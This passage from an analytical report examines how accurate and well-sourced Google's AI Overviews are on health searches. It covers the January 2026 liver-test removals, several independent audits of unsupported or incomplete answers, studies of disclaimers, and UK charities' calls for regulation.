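The correction would also have to work when the same search is worded slightly differently. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 searches, such as changing "what is" to "what's", abbreviating a word or adding a question mark. They compared the sources before and after on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The average for AI Overviews was 0.49, about 29% lower than when they ran the same search twice. Shortening "liver function test" to "LFT" is the same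 sort of edit, so it could easily lead an AI Overview to cite different pages and give different numbers.

NHS librarians had a similar experience. For NHS Knowledge and Library Services' *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode*, 13 volunteers tried the two features on health policy and on questions that a clinician or patient might ask. Minor rewording changed the answers' emphasis, format and choice of sources, so a good answer to one wording is weak evidence that other wordings will get good answers.

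The Guardian's findings on 11 January look most like the result of a block on exact searches. Chance is a less likely explanation, because Google showed summaries for the two short phrases but not for the two full questions, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. In the American searches that Xu and colleagues collected, those beginning with a question word were nearly seven times as likely as others to get a summary.

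In a 2024 post, Google said that it didn't simply "fix" queries one by one, but that it had established processes for removing answers that break its content policies, which cover potentially harmful information. A removal of this kind would therefore not be new. If Google used those policies here, it had presumably accepted at least part of the British Liver Trust's complaint, but it told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals.

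Removing a summary also doesn't help people who have already read it. Someone who saw the list in December and cancelled an appointment would have had to learn about the problem from the news. Even someone who repeated the search might not realise anything had changed. Xu and colleagues found that the code of seven results pages contained a message saying an AI Overview was unavailable, but the message was hidden from the reader.

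### What "not inaccurate" leaves out

Google removed some of the summaries but said its clinicians had found that many of the examples were "not inaccurate" and were supported by high-quality websites. It also said it worked on "broad improvements" where a summary missed some context.

The National Academy of Medicine framework that the clinicians used, *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, came out of a 2021 project that Google's YouTube sponsored. The experts who wrote it took no payment, and YouTube's staff attended only the first hour of their four closed meetings. The framework's main weakness here is that the experts designed it to help social media companies recognise credible organisations, and chose not to assess the information those organisations publish. They wrote that the credibility of a source is "by no means a guarantee" of quality.

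The framework also covered only government bodies and non-profit organisations in the United States. It did not cover commercial publishers such as WebMD, or the Indian source in the liver answer that the charities recorded in 2025. A reviewer could follow it carefully without checking whether an American reference range suits a patient in the UK.

Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the sources was largely unrelated to how accurately AI Overviews reported them. Even a faithful summary may be a poor answer. Agnoli and colleagues compared how well the cited pages supported each AI Overview with its score for accuracy and completeness, and found almost no correlation (0.01). Of the points that the summaries lost for accuracy, 89% were for missing content and 11% for false statements. A language model did the scoring, using criteria written by doctors, so the exact percentages are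 uncertain. But the gap is wide enough that a reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss most of the problems identified under those criteria.

This can happen with the liver list even though a clinician who checked every line against Mayo Clinic's page would find no mistake. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust objected that Google presented the tests in bold, which made it easy to miss that the numbers "might not even be the right ones". A patient who hears over the phone that her ALT is 110, twice the upper limit of 55 on Mayo Clinic's list, might read the line for ALP by mistake. ALP is a different enzyme, but its name differs by one letter and it is measured in the same units. Its upper limit on the list is 129, so her result would look normal.

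The NHS librarians found a similar problem that didn't involve numbers. One of them asked what to do about a son who had been in contact with someone with meningitis. The summary covered diagnosis and treatment but not what to do after contact. Even if every sentence was true, a parent wouldn't have known from it whether the son needed preventive antibiotics.

Google's clinicians and the British Liver Trust may therefore have agreed about the numbers. The clinicians judged whether the statements were true and well sourced, while the charity was worried about what a patient would conclude from them. The charity's standard is more useful for this kind of search, because people often make it with their own results in front of them. Google partly conceded this by promising to improve summaries that miss context, although it treated missing context as separate from inaccuracy.

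### "Nit-picking a single search result"

Hebditch called the removals "excellent news", but warned that people who worded their question differently might still get a misleading answer. *AI-generated health summaries removed*, from the British diabetes charity DRWF, quotes her as saying that her bigger concern was that this was "nit-picking a single search result". She said Google could "just shut off" the AI Overview for that search without dealing with the wider problem of AI Overviews for health. Sue Farrington, chair of the Patient Information Forum, also welcomed the change but called it "only the very first step".

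The objection is fair, and the reworded searches supported it on the day. The removal was still useful, because "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" is an obvious search, and everyone who typed it afterwards avoided that particular list. The larger weakness is that Google had the charities' example by July 2025 but removed the summary only after a newspaper had published it. If corrections depend on press coverage, the answers most likely to be fixed are those that journalists happen to find, and a bad answer about a rare disease could stay up for years.

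It is not entirely clear whether the summaries stayed offline. On 29 January the British Liver Trust announced that Google had "adjusted" its summaries about liver blood tests. Its chief executive, Pamela Healy, used almost the same words as Hebditch had earlier in the month, but welcomed "improvements" in the summaries rather than their "removal". Google may have restored them in a better version. The charity may equally have been describing the removal loosely, since it published no new text or screenshot.

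### The answers that stayed up

AI Overviews on cancer and mental health remained available after Google removed the liver summaries. According to Business Standard, Google said it kept them because they linked to well-known and reputable sources. This doesn't explain why Google removed the liver summaries, because it had defended the examples in general on the same grounds. Google has not given a reason. One guess is that the liver searches asked for a list of numbers that ordinary results could supply, so Google lost little by withholding the summary.

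The outlets did not recheck every answer, so the evidence on some of them is thin.

| Answer | After the Guardian's investigation | Latest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range for liver blood tests or liver function tests | Removed by 11 January | No AI Overview on 13 January, according to Gizmodo; "adjusted" by 29 January, according to the British Liver Trust |
| "Lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" | Still shown when the Guardian checked | Probably removed soon afterwards |
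| Vaginal cancer symptoms and tests | Still shown | Corrected on the Pap test when Tom's Guide searched in January |
| Pancreatic cancer and diet | Cancer summaries still available | No published repeat of this search |
| Psychosis and eating disorders | Mental health summaries still available | Similar errors in Mind's informal test, around February |

An outsider saw a corrected summary for only one answer in the table, the one about vaginal cancer. A corrected summary is the best outcome for the reader.

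Nobody appears to have published a check of the exact liver searches after 13 January. Later research shows that Google did not withdraw AI Overviews from health as a whole. In September, Agnoli and colleagues still got one for nearly all their health questions, though they searched in American English and their questions were much longer than "lft reference range". In November, Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, quoted Hebditch as saying there were "currently no consistent safeguards" to ensure that AI answers about health come from reliable sources.

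Checking what the liver searches return now would not be hard. Running each of the 120 wordings above 20 times would take 2,400 searches, fewer than Agnoli and colleagues made in three days. The searches would have to come from Britain and cover AI Mode as well as AI Overviews, because Google has since combined the two. A patient who no longer gets the old list at the top of the page might still get it by asking a follow-up question.

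## How often AI Overviews on health are wrong or incomplete

The Guardian and the charities looked for mistakes, so their examples can't show how common mistakes are. An audit gives a better estimate because researchers choose a large set of questions in advance and score every summary Google returns. Several teams have audited AI Overviews, with results ranging from about 5% of health claims lacking support to 78% of the available points lost. The results differ mostly because the teams counted different things.

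### Two answers on the same page

In April 2025, Hu and colleagues searched Google from New York using 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. About two-thirds came straight from a public collection of real searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The rest were 157 yes-or-no questions, each worded three ways (for example, whether juice is safe for infants or whether it is unsafe).

On 322 of the results pages, Google answered the question with both an AI Overview and a featured snippet. The researchers judged 32.3% of these pairs inconsistent. For a reader who looked only at the text that Google highlights in most of these answers, 40.7% of the pairs were inconsistent.

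The two answers flatly contradicted each other in only about six pairs, but they gave different numbers in 18.7% of pairs. Baby acne, for example, clears up within "a few weeks or months" according to the AI Overview, but within days or a couple of weeks according to the snippet. In another 11.8% of pairs, the answers differed on conditions or on how serious a risk was. Both answers about sleeping positions in pregnancy recommended the left side, but only the snippet mentioned a higher risk of stillbirth in other positions.

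One of the direct contradictions was about feta cheese. The AI Overview warned that it could be unsafe in pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk may contain Listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage, so the right answer depends on whether the milk was pasteurised.

The study only partly tests Google's claim that the accuracy of AI Overviews is "on a par" with that of featured snippets, mainly because the researchers did not judge which answer was correct. If every flat contradiction and mismatched number meant that at least one of the two answers was wrong, the error rates of the two features would add up to at least 20.5%. If the features were also equally accurate, each would be wrong at least 10% of the time. Counting every mismatch as an error is too harsh, since two different estimates of how long baby acne lasts may both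 be reasonable. But Google's claim could be true even if both features were often wrong.

About 11% of AI Overviews advised the reader to consult a health professional, compared with 7% of snippets. Google says that summaries for many health searches will include such a reminder, and 11% is not many. However, some questions don't need one, and the researchers acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which do. Among the questions with safe and unsafe versions, where this advice matters more, between 13% and 21% of AI Overviews explicitly told the reader to see a professional.

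The researchers also found 157 AI Overviews that were in the code of results pages but that Google had hidden from the reader. These were worse than the visible ones. They often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, and only 31% of those with a snippet on the same page agreed with it, compared with 67% of visible summaries. Google evidently catches some poor summaries after Gemini has written them.

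### Which sites the summaries cite

Twelve days after the Guardian's investigation, the company SE Ranking published a much larger study of the sources that AI Overviews cite. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) covers 50,807 German-language health searches that the company ran from Berlin in December 2025. The summaries contained 465,823 citations. YouTube was the most cited site, with 4.43% of them, followed by the public broadcaster NDR with 3.04%. Government bodies and academic journals together accounted for just over 1%.

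SE Ranking sells search-marketing software, and its article advertises a tool for tracking which sites AI Overviews cite. The company benefits if publishers believe that the summaries choose sources differently from ordinary search. This is a reason to look closely at how it interpreted its counts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

Google objected to extrapolating from German searches to other regions, according to eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* (2026). It also said that hospitals and licensed doctors publish on YouTube. TechSpot reported that Google pointed to the study's finding that 24 of the 25 most cited videos came from medical channels. Those 25 videos accounted for less than 1% of the YouTube citations, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

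More than 95% of the citations went to sites other than YouTube, so the finding is less alarming than it may seem. SE Ranking also classed 65.55% of all citations as coming from less reliable sources, but it sorted them by type of publisher without checking the content of the pages. It counted online pharmacies as more reliable, although they have products to sell. A cardiologist's lecture on a hospital's YouTube channel presumably counted as less reliable, because general platforms did.

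Hannah van Kolfschooten, a researcher in AI, health and law at the University of Basel, said the study showed that the risks were "structural, not anecdotal" and made it hard for Google to argue that harmful answers were rare. The study can't show whether harmful answers are rare, because SE Ranking did not assess whether any of the answers were correct.

Google's objection about Germany carries less weight now that researchers in Hamburg have studied the American version of Google. *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews* (Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) covers results for 900 health queries. AI Overviews appeared for 87.7% of the queries, and YouTube was the second most cited source. The overlap between the summaries' sources and the ordinary results was 46.2%. This study, too, measured sources, so it provides no error rate.

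Both studies concluded that AI Overviews favour YouTube more than ordinary search does, but Xu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their American health searches, 10.7% of AI Overview citations went to social media and other sites with little editorial control, including YouTube, compared with 26.7% of links on the rest of the first page. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the most common sites in their sample, with social media and shops making up 17% of AI Overview citations and 35% of ordinary links.

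The results probably differ partly because the teams counted different things as ordinary results. Google often shows a separate box of videos alongside its list of links. SE Ranking left those boxes out, which lowered YouTube's share of ordinary search. Xu and colleagues collected every link on the first page, an average of about 32, so they probably included the boxes. Their comparison is more realistic because users also see the boxes.

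Agnoli and colleagues excluded videos and found only modest differences between the pages cited in AI Overviews and the top five ordinary results. The US National Institutes of Health supplied about 12% of the pages in both groups. The Cleveland Clinic's share was 4.7% in AI Overviews and 8.0% in the ordinary results, while WebMD's was 2.0% and 1.4%. On average, 59% of the pages cited in a summary came from an official institution or named a qualified author or reviewer, compared with 64% of the ordinary results. A difference of that size could not explain many bad answers. The study also found that source quality was only weakly related to summary quality.

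### Claims without support

Two other studies checked the summaries' content, but neither focused on health. The Decoder reported that Oumi, an AI start-up working for the New York Times, examined 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. According to Search Engine Land, 85% of the AI Overviews were correct in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after it had switched to Gemini 3.

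Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, so readers were less able to confirm the answers even though more of them were correct. Google said the study had "serious holes". Even if the study were sound, it would be a poor guide to the quality of medical advice, because it tested short factual questions, which have one right answer and rarely need a warning.

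Xu and colleagues studied in more detail whether cited pages support the summaries, using 7,583 summaries from trending American searches in March and April 2026. A language model split each summary into single factual claims and compared every claim with the text of all the pages the summary cited. Of 98,020 claims, 89.0% had at least general support. The researchers counted the other 11.0% as unsupported: 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed.

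Health had the lowest share of unsupported claims of any subject, at 5.2%. But that figure comes from only 74 health summaries. At an average of 13 claims each, they would contain fewer than 1,000 claims, so a few bad summaries could change the figure noticeably.

The 11.0% may also be too high. The researchers did not read social media or video pages, so a claim that came from a YouTube video would look unsupported. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The software seems to have worked well, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

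The method has a more serious limitation for health, because it examines only what is in the summary and can't detect missing advice.

### How doctors' criteria turn an answer into a score

To detect missing advice, researchers need a list of what a good answer should contain. Doctors wrote such a list, called a rubric, for each question in HealthBench, the question set that Agnoli and colleagues used in September 2026. Agnoli's team submitted 3,611 questions from the United States and obtained usable text from 3,474 AI Overviews, which they marked against 41,180 criteria, typically 12 per question.

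About 70% of the criteria describe something the answer should include, and meeting one earns up to 10 points. The rest describe something to avoid, and an answer that includes it loses up to 10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, after a missed dose. The score is the total after deductions, divided by the most points an answer could earn.

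Suppose someone asks what to do after forgetting last night's warfarin tablet. The deduction in the table below is real, but the other three criteria are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Category | Points | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to skip the missed tablet if it is now the next day | Accuracy | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Says to tell the clinic that monitors the treatment | Completeness | +5 | Not met | Met |
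| Lists signs of bleeding or a clot that need urgent care | Completeness | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a double dose | Accuracy | −8 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | **20 available** | **7 ÷ 20 = 35%** | **(5 + 8 − 8) ÷ 20 = 25%** |

Summary A scores full marks for accuracy but zero for completeness, and 35% overall. Summary B is more thorough, but following it could cause dangerous bleeding. Their overall scores are close even though most people would much rather receive A, so an average score is a poor measure of how dangerous the answers are.

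An answer can also lose accuracy points without containing anything false. If a third summary contained only "ask your pharmacist", it would miss the 7 points for the correct instruction and score zero for accuracy.

### What was missing and what was wrong

The AI Overviews received 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score does not mean that nearly half of what the summaries stated was wrong. Very roughly, out of every 100 accuracy points, they lost 41 for leaving something out and 5 for getting something wrong.

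Some of those errors were still serious. For 2,065 of the summaries, the doctors' criteria included at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and about 458 of these (22.2%) made such a claim. One claim to avoid was that a patient could have blood tests every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days.

The 22.2% figure does not measure how often AI Overviews on health are harmful, because the criteria cover inaccurate claims as well as dangerous ones, and doctors may have been more likely to name a claim when a question was likely to produce mistakes. The 458 summaries are about 13% of all 3,474. That could be an underestimate for this set of questions, because the other summaries may contain errors that no doctor anticipated.

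The summaries did much better on a more general check for factual errors, which 93.4% passed across 861 questions. But among those that passed and also had a specific claim to avoid, 28% made that claim. The grader apparently found more errors when it was given a specific claim to look for. The same could be true of people, including the clinicians who reviewed the Guardian's examples for Google.

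AI Overviews handled emergencies best. In 413 cases about how urgently someone needed care, 94.9% of the summaries gave appropriate advice. That is a good result for a system that receives only one message, but about 21 summaries gave the wrong advice. Questions about emergencies also had the highest combined score for accuracy and completeness, at 62.0%.

The lowest combined score, 19.5%, was for questions that test whether advice suits local conditions and guidelines. This fits the British charities' complaint about American advice. But the researchers had set Google to search as if from the United States, so it had some reason to treat the user as American.

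### The automated grader and the long questions

The researchers could not mark 41,180 criteria by hand, and none of their coders had clinical training, so they used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that HealthBench's creators had tested as a grader. On a sample of 3,000 older chatbot answers, GPT-4.1's agreement with doctors was 0.707, where 1 is perfect. The doctors' agreement with one another was slightly lower, at 0.681.

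This is reasonable evidence that the grader was at least as consistent as a doctor, but the test covered only 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many questions. About 85% of the criteria in the audit were specific to one question, and GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at judging those. The sample also contained no AI Overviews.

The questions were also much longer than most searches. Half had more than 31 words, whereas "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" has nine. In 1,445 cases, the researchers entered all of a person's messages from a chatbot conversation as one Google search. Few people would search that way, and these searches left out the chatbot's replies, which might have explained the later messages.

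To test whether very long questions caused the low scores, the researchers repeated the analysis with 1,714 single messages of 44 words or fewer. The combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6%, almost the same as the 39.3% for all questions, which suggests that the very long questions were not the cause. However, even a 30-word question is unlike a typical search.

Completeness scores were probably also lower because the doctors wrote their criteria for chatbots, which can give longer answers than an AI Overview. But longer summaries scored only slightly higher, so lack of space is unlikely to explain most of the missing content. The researchers did not mark featured snippets or ordinary web pages against the same criteria. Those might have scored even lower, so the audit can't show whether AI Overviews leave people worse informed than the results below them.

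### Why the rates differ

The studies appear to conflict most on how often sources support the claims. Xu and colleagues found 11.0% of claims unsupported, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages failed to support about 43% of the statements they could check. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no link.

The estimate of 43% includes a correction. The researchers used HallOumi, a model that compares a statement with a source, and it found support for 47.1% of the statements. They then checked 100 statements by hand. HallOumi had recognised 76.1% of the statements that people judged supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those that people judged unsupported (its specificity). It was therefore too strict, and a standard formula corrects for that:

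true support rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

That leaves 43.3% unsupported. Because the check covered only 100 statements, the true support rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%, which is still far below the 89.0% that Xu and colleagues found.

Some of the gap comes from different rules about what counts as support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited, but Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages linked to each statement. If a summary had eight links and Google attached a correct sentence about concussion to the wrong one, the sentence would pass the first audit and fail the second. The stricter rule is closer to what readers experience, since someone checking a sentence will probably click the link beside it.

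The subjects of the searches also matter. Half of the searches in the study by Xu and colleagues were about sport, and a match result is easier to copy correctly than advice on a drug. The health questions in the other audit were longer and harder, and answers to the more complex ones were somewhat less well supported by their sources.

The other figures measure different faults. The last column of the table shows whether each measure could have detected the problem with the list of normal liver values.

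| Study | What counted against the summary | Result | Could it catch the liver list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Disagreeing with the featured snippet | 32.3% of 322 pairs | Only if a snippet gave different information |
| Oumi's test, in Search Engine Land | Answering a short factual question wrongly | 9% of answers with Gemini 3 | Probably not |
| Xu and colleagues | Making a claim that no cited page supports | 11.0% of claims; 5.2% for health | Not if the numbers matched a cited page |
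| Agnoli and colleagues, grounding | Making a statement that its own links do not support | About 43% of checkable statements | Not if the numbers matched the linked page |
| Agnoli and colleagues, specific errors | Making a claim that doctors said to avoid | 22.2% of 2,065 summaries | Only if the doctors foresaw the problem |
| Agnoli and colleagues, completeness | Leaving out content that doctors wanted | 78.4% of points lost | Yes, if the doctors asked for the missing warning |

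SE Ranking and the Hamburg researchers are not in the table because they measured only where the information came from.

### The liver list as an error of omission

None of the teams reported a result for the liver search, but the list would probably have lost points on a doctor's rubric for failing to tell patients to use their own laboratory's ranges and to warn them that normal results do not rule out serious disease.

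Missing content was also the most common fault in the 3,474 summaries that Agnoli and colleagues marked. The liver answer therefore looks like an ordinary failure of AI Overviews, and other searches probably produce similar ones. The advice that people with pancreatic cancer avoid high-fat foods was a different kind of failure, a claim that doctors would have said to leave out. Such claims were less common but still appeared in more than a fifth of the summaries whose criteria named one.

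The completeness score doesn't show how often an omission is as dangerous as the one in the liver answer. A summary loses points for leaving out either a helpful detail or a warning, and the published averages don't separate the two. All of the rates are also hard to apply to British patients, because every team searched from the United States or Germany. An audit with American settings would not detect answers that give American units to British users.

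Agnoli and colleagues have published their full dataset, so other researchers could look for omissions like this one. They would need to identify the criteria that require a warning, have doctors decide which of those warnings could prevent false reassurance, and count the summaries that left them out.

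## Warnings, charities and calls for rules from February to November 2026

Google says its AI Overviews tell people when they should check the information, but in February 2026 the Guardian reported that these warnings were easy to miss. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the opening of which appears on the MIT Media Lab's website, says AI Overviews carried no disclaimer where people first saw medical advice. *Investigation Reveals New Risks for Google Users*, a second-hand account from Roya News, adds that the warning appeared only after a click on "Show More", in smaller and less noticeable text.

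According to Roya News, Google said the summaries encourage people to consult specialists and not to rely fully on automated answers. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Gemini can write "See your doctor" into the visible part of a summary as medical advice without warning readers, as a disclaimer would, that the summary itself may be wrong.

Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, told the newspaper that disclaimers interrupt people's "automatic trust" in an answer. He also said that people may misjudge their symptoms or leave out something important, so an answer can be wrong for them even when the AI has made no mistake.

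### Whether disclaimers change what people do

The evidence is weak, but it gives little reason to expect a general disclaimer to help much. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about five problems, including chest pain, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Seven of the chatbot's answers carried a disclaimer. The disclaimer's effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion was mixed across conversations.

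The study could not isolate the disclaimer's effect because the wording of the disclaimers varied, the answers with and without them differed in other ways, and everyone saw the conversations in the same order. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do when ill.

Participants were fairly good at recognising bad advice, rating their trust in it about two points lower on a seven-point scale. But 36% accepted inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision and 27% about chest pain, compared with 11% for heartburn. The researchers decided which answers were accurate, and no clinician reviewed their decisions. Participants also tended to find the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative, so tentative wording may not warn people.

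*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a smaller study done as a student project, looked at where the disclaimer appears. It collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages with no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. Average ratings of the disclaimer's influence ranged from 3.12 to 3.40 out of 5, and the differences were not statistically significant. The 3.12 came from passages with no disclaimer, which suggests that many participants didn't understand the question or didn't take it literally. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so more trustworthy.

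Neither study tested AI Overviews or a warning hidden behind a click. Google should still move the warning to the top, because people who never expand the summary don't see the warning, and the change would take very little work. A specific warning would probably help more. *Invisible prescribers* (van Kolfschooten and Gross, 2025) gives the example of someone asking Google whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. A notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help that person decide whether to take the ibuprofen. They could act on a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that a pharmacist should check the combination.

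Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reported in July that users could also avoid the summaries by choosing to see only web links in Google's Advanced Search settings, but that parents and schools could not turn off AI Overviews. The article covered Common Sense Media's tests, in which Google's AI search features gave correct and incorrect answers with similar confidence, so readers couldn't tell from an answer's tone when to look elsewhere.

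### Mind's commission on AI and mental health

Mind announced a year-long commission on AI and mental health in February 2026. The Patient Information Forum (PIF) presented it as a response to the Guardian's investigation, but its scope is much wider than search. Digital Health's *Mind to tackle AI mental health concerns with new commission* (2026) reported that the commission would examine AI as a substitute for therapy, crisis support and clinical guidance, and would publish regular reports. Its planned members included clinicians, technologists, ethicists, policymakers and people who have had mental health problems.

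The commission began work on 9 July and is due to run for 12 months. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) lists three priorities:

- expanding access to mental health support for underserved and marginalised communities
- giving people clear guidance on AI and mental health
- campaigning for stronger regulation that holds companies to account

The third priority settled part of the conclusion before the commission had called for evidence. At the launch, Mind published its own figures on people who had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health in the previous year. Of these users, 60% had used it instead of formal support such as a GP or talking therapy. Within that 60%, 31% said they preferred AI (about 19% of all these users) and 18% said they could not get formal support (about 11%).

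A safer chatbot might help both groups, but a shorter wait for therapy would do more for people who couldn't get an appointment. Mind is calling for same-day, open-access support in person.

The charity also said nearly 10% of the safeguarding concerns reported to it since January involved AI, compared with none before 2026. It did not say how many cases there were, and some of the increase could come from staff becoming more alert to AI after the news coverage. The figure is still a warning sign, because safeguarding concerns are about particular people who may be at risk.

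Most of this evidence concerns chatbots, which can do harm in ways that a single summary cannot. Lily Shervington, a mindfulness teacher who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, told Mind that a chatbot's constant follow-up questions can trap someone in loops of thought. This could happen even if every answer were accurate. The problem is becoming more relevant to Google Search now that Google has combined AI Overviews with the conversational AI Mode.

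### The open letter to the AI minister

On 2 November 2026 the Patient Information Forum published an open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the UK's new Minister for Artificial Intelligence. Its 115 signatories included Marie Curie, Macmillan Cancer Support, Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and Liver UK. The charities had addressed many of their 2025 requests to Google, but this letter asked the government to bring together AI companies, regulators, the health system and patient organisations to agree minimum safety standards for chatbots as well as search.

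They also want a framework for monitoring how AI health information affects patient safety, public health and health inequalities. The Patient Information Forum's *Open letter* lists five more requests, which would have affected the disputed answers to different degrees.

| Request | Likely effect on the disputed answers |
|---|---|
| A recognised scheme for verifying British health information | Little until AI companies use it to choose their sources |
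| Priority for NHS and accredited British sources | Fewer foreign drug names and units, but Gemini could still leave out a vital condition |
| Guidance on high-risk topics where people should go to trusted services | Better answers on psychosis and eating disorders, if Google can recognise the searches |
| Mandatory warnings that AI-generated health information may be inaccurate | Uncertain, given the evidence on disclaimers |
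| Directions to the NHS, professionals and support organisations | More of the links to support that the charities found missing |

As in 2025, PIF stands to gain from the verification scheme, which would build on its PIF TICK. The monitoring framework is probably the most valuable proposal, because it could show whether the others worked.

Liver UK gave three survey figures to explain why it had signed. The first is that 6 in 10 British clinicians have had to correct AI-generated misinformation. It probably comes from the 2026 Future Health Index, a survey by the health technology company Philips, since an earlier Patient Information Forum (PIF) article cites that survey's global report for a figure of 7 in 10. Neither figure covers how often clinicians make these corrections or which AI tools were responsible. PIF also cites the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a trade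 body, for a finding that 8 in 10 GPs see patients with misinformation every week. That finding gives a frequency, but PIF's wording doesn't limit it to misinformation from AI.

Liver UK does not name a source for its other two figures. One is that 4 in 10 people reported seeing misleading health information online in late 2025, up from 1 in 10 in 2023. This figure covers everything online, so it can't show how much AI contributed.

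The other figure is that more than 1 in 3 people aged 18 to 24 know someone who was seriously harmed after making a health decision based on false or misleading information. Many people can know the same injured person, so the rate of harm could be much lower. If 1 person in 100 had been harmed and everyone knew 50 people well enough to hear about it, about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would know at least one victim. The figure also isn't specific to AI.

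In PIF's announcement, Knut Schroeder, a GP in Bristol, said patients might delay seeking care for serious symptoms or arrive overly anxious after an incorrect self-diagnosis. He said he spent valuable time "untangling AI errors" in his practice, but did not describe a particular case. PIF's campaign page mentions no reply from Narayan.

### Harm that leaves no record

Harm from AI answers would be hard to monitor because an answer may leave no record that a doctor, regulator or researcher can examine. DeVerna and colleagues, including the computer scientist Filippo Menczer, described this lack of records in a paper first posted in May 2026. By contrast, doctors normally record their advice in the patient's notes, an injury from a drug can lead to a report to the regulator, and a misleading advertisement stays visible long enough for someone to complain.

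According to the paper, an injury is hard to trace back to an answer because only the company can see the exchange and because a fluent, confident answer gives the reader no sign that anything has gone wrong. If a patient skips a liver appointment and falls ill years later, the doctor would need to know what the patient searched for, what the summary said and why the patient didn't go.

This explains why nobody has counted the injuries, but it doesn't show that there are many. The same records would be missing if the system rarely harmed anyone. The argument is also weaker for AI Overviews than for private chatbot conversations, because outsiders can run Google searches and save the results, as several research teams have done. But they can't see which summaries patients read or what those patients did next.

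DeVerna and colleagues propose giving people a right to retrieve their own health exchanges. To make harm more visible, they also propose that companies should report harmful exchanges, including those flagged internally, to a system like the one for drug side effects. Independent researchers should also have continuing access to the systems the public uses, in all the languages they serve.

A reporting system works because one doctor may see a single odd reaction while the regulator sees 50 similar ones. It could work well for the advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat, since a dietitian might notice a patient losing weight, ask why and report the answer. It would work badly for false reassurance, because someone who thinks they are healthy has nothing to report. Researchers could look for those cases by following people who made the same search, but they would need medical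 records as well as Google's data.

The paper acknowledges some of the difficulties. Companies that report on themselves decide what counts as harm and have a commercial reason to report little. The European Union already requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data, but compliance has fallen well short. Wider access could also expose sensitive information. To let patients retrieve old AI Overviews, Google would have to store them and link them to each patient, and someone searching about HIV or an abusive partner might not want such a record to exist.

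### What stricter rules could cost

DeVerna and colleagues also want AI systems to answer health questions only from sources vetted by medical bodies. They complain that systems now handle a question about chest pain like one about restaurant hours. That is too harsh on Google, which at least promises a higher standard for health searches. Vetting would not stop Gemini from summarising a good page badly, and it could leave people with rare diseases without an answer until somebody approved a suitable page.

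Their most forceful proposal would extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance and remove any protection that harmful AI health content has under Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Companies would then have a financial reason to prevent errors before anyone got hurt. But Google might respond by withdrawing useful answers along with dangerous ones.

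In an American survey from early 2026 that the paper cites, 65% of people who used AI for health advice said wanting quick information was a major reason, and 36% said they were more comfortable looking up health questions privately. AI can put a specialist's letter into plain language or explain a diagnosis again. It may be the only affordable source of advice for someone who can't see a doctor. But the paper also cites evidence that answers in other languages are less accurate than those in English, so some of the people who depend on AI most may get the least accurate advice.

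*Critical AI Health Literacy as Liberation Technology* describes patients who used AI to translate clinical jargon, gather scattered medical records and write successful insurance appeals. It links such practices to better health outcomes, but cites research from 2015, well before today's chatbots. The examples show what capable patients can do with AI but don't measure its average effect. PIF's director, Sophie Randall, acknowledged in the November announcement that AI can provide quick and accessible answers, particularly when people find it hard to reach the health service.

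The benefits of AI health answers are a good reason not to ban them, but a much weaker reason to oppose error reporting or visible warnings, since neither would stop anyone from getting a quick answer. Vetted sources and malpractice liability involve a harder trade-off.

### The rules that already apply

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. It also requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. Such labels identify text as AI-generated, which the name "AI Overview" already does, but they do not ensure that medical advice is correct.

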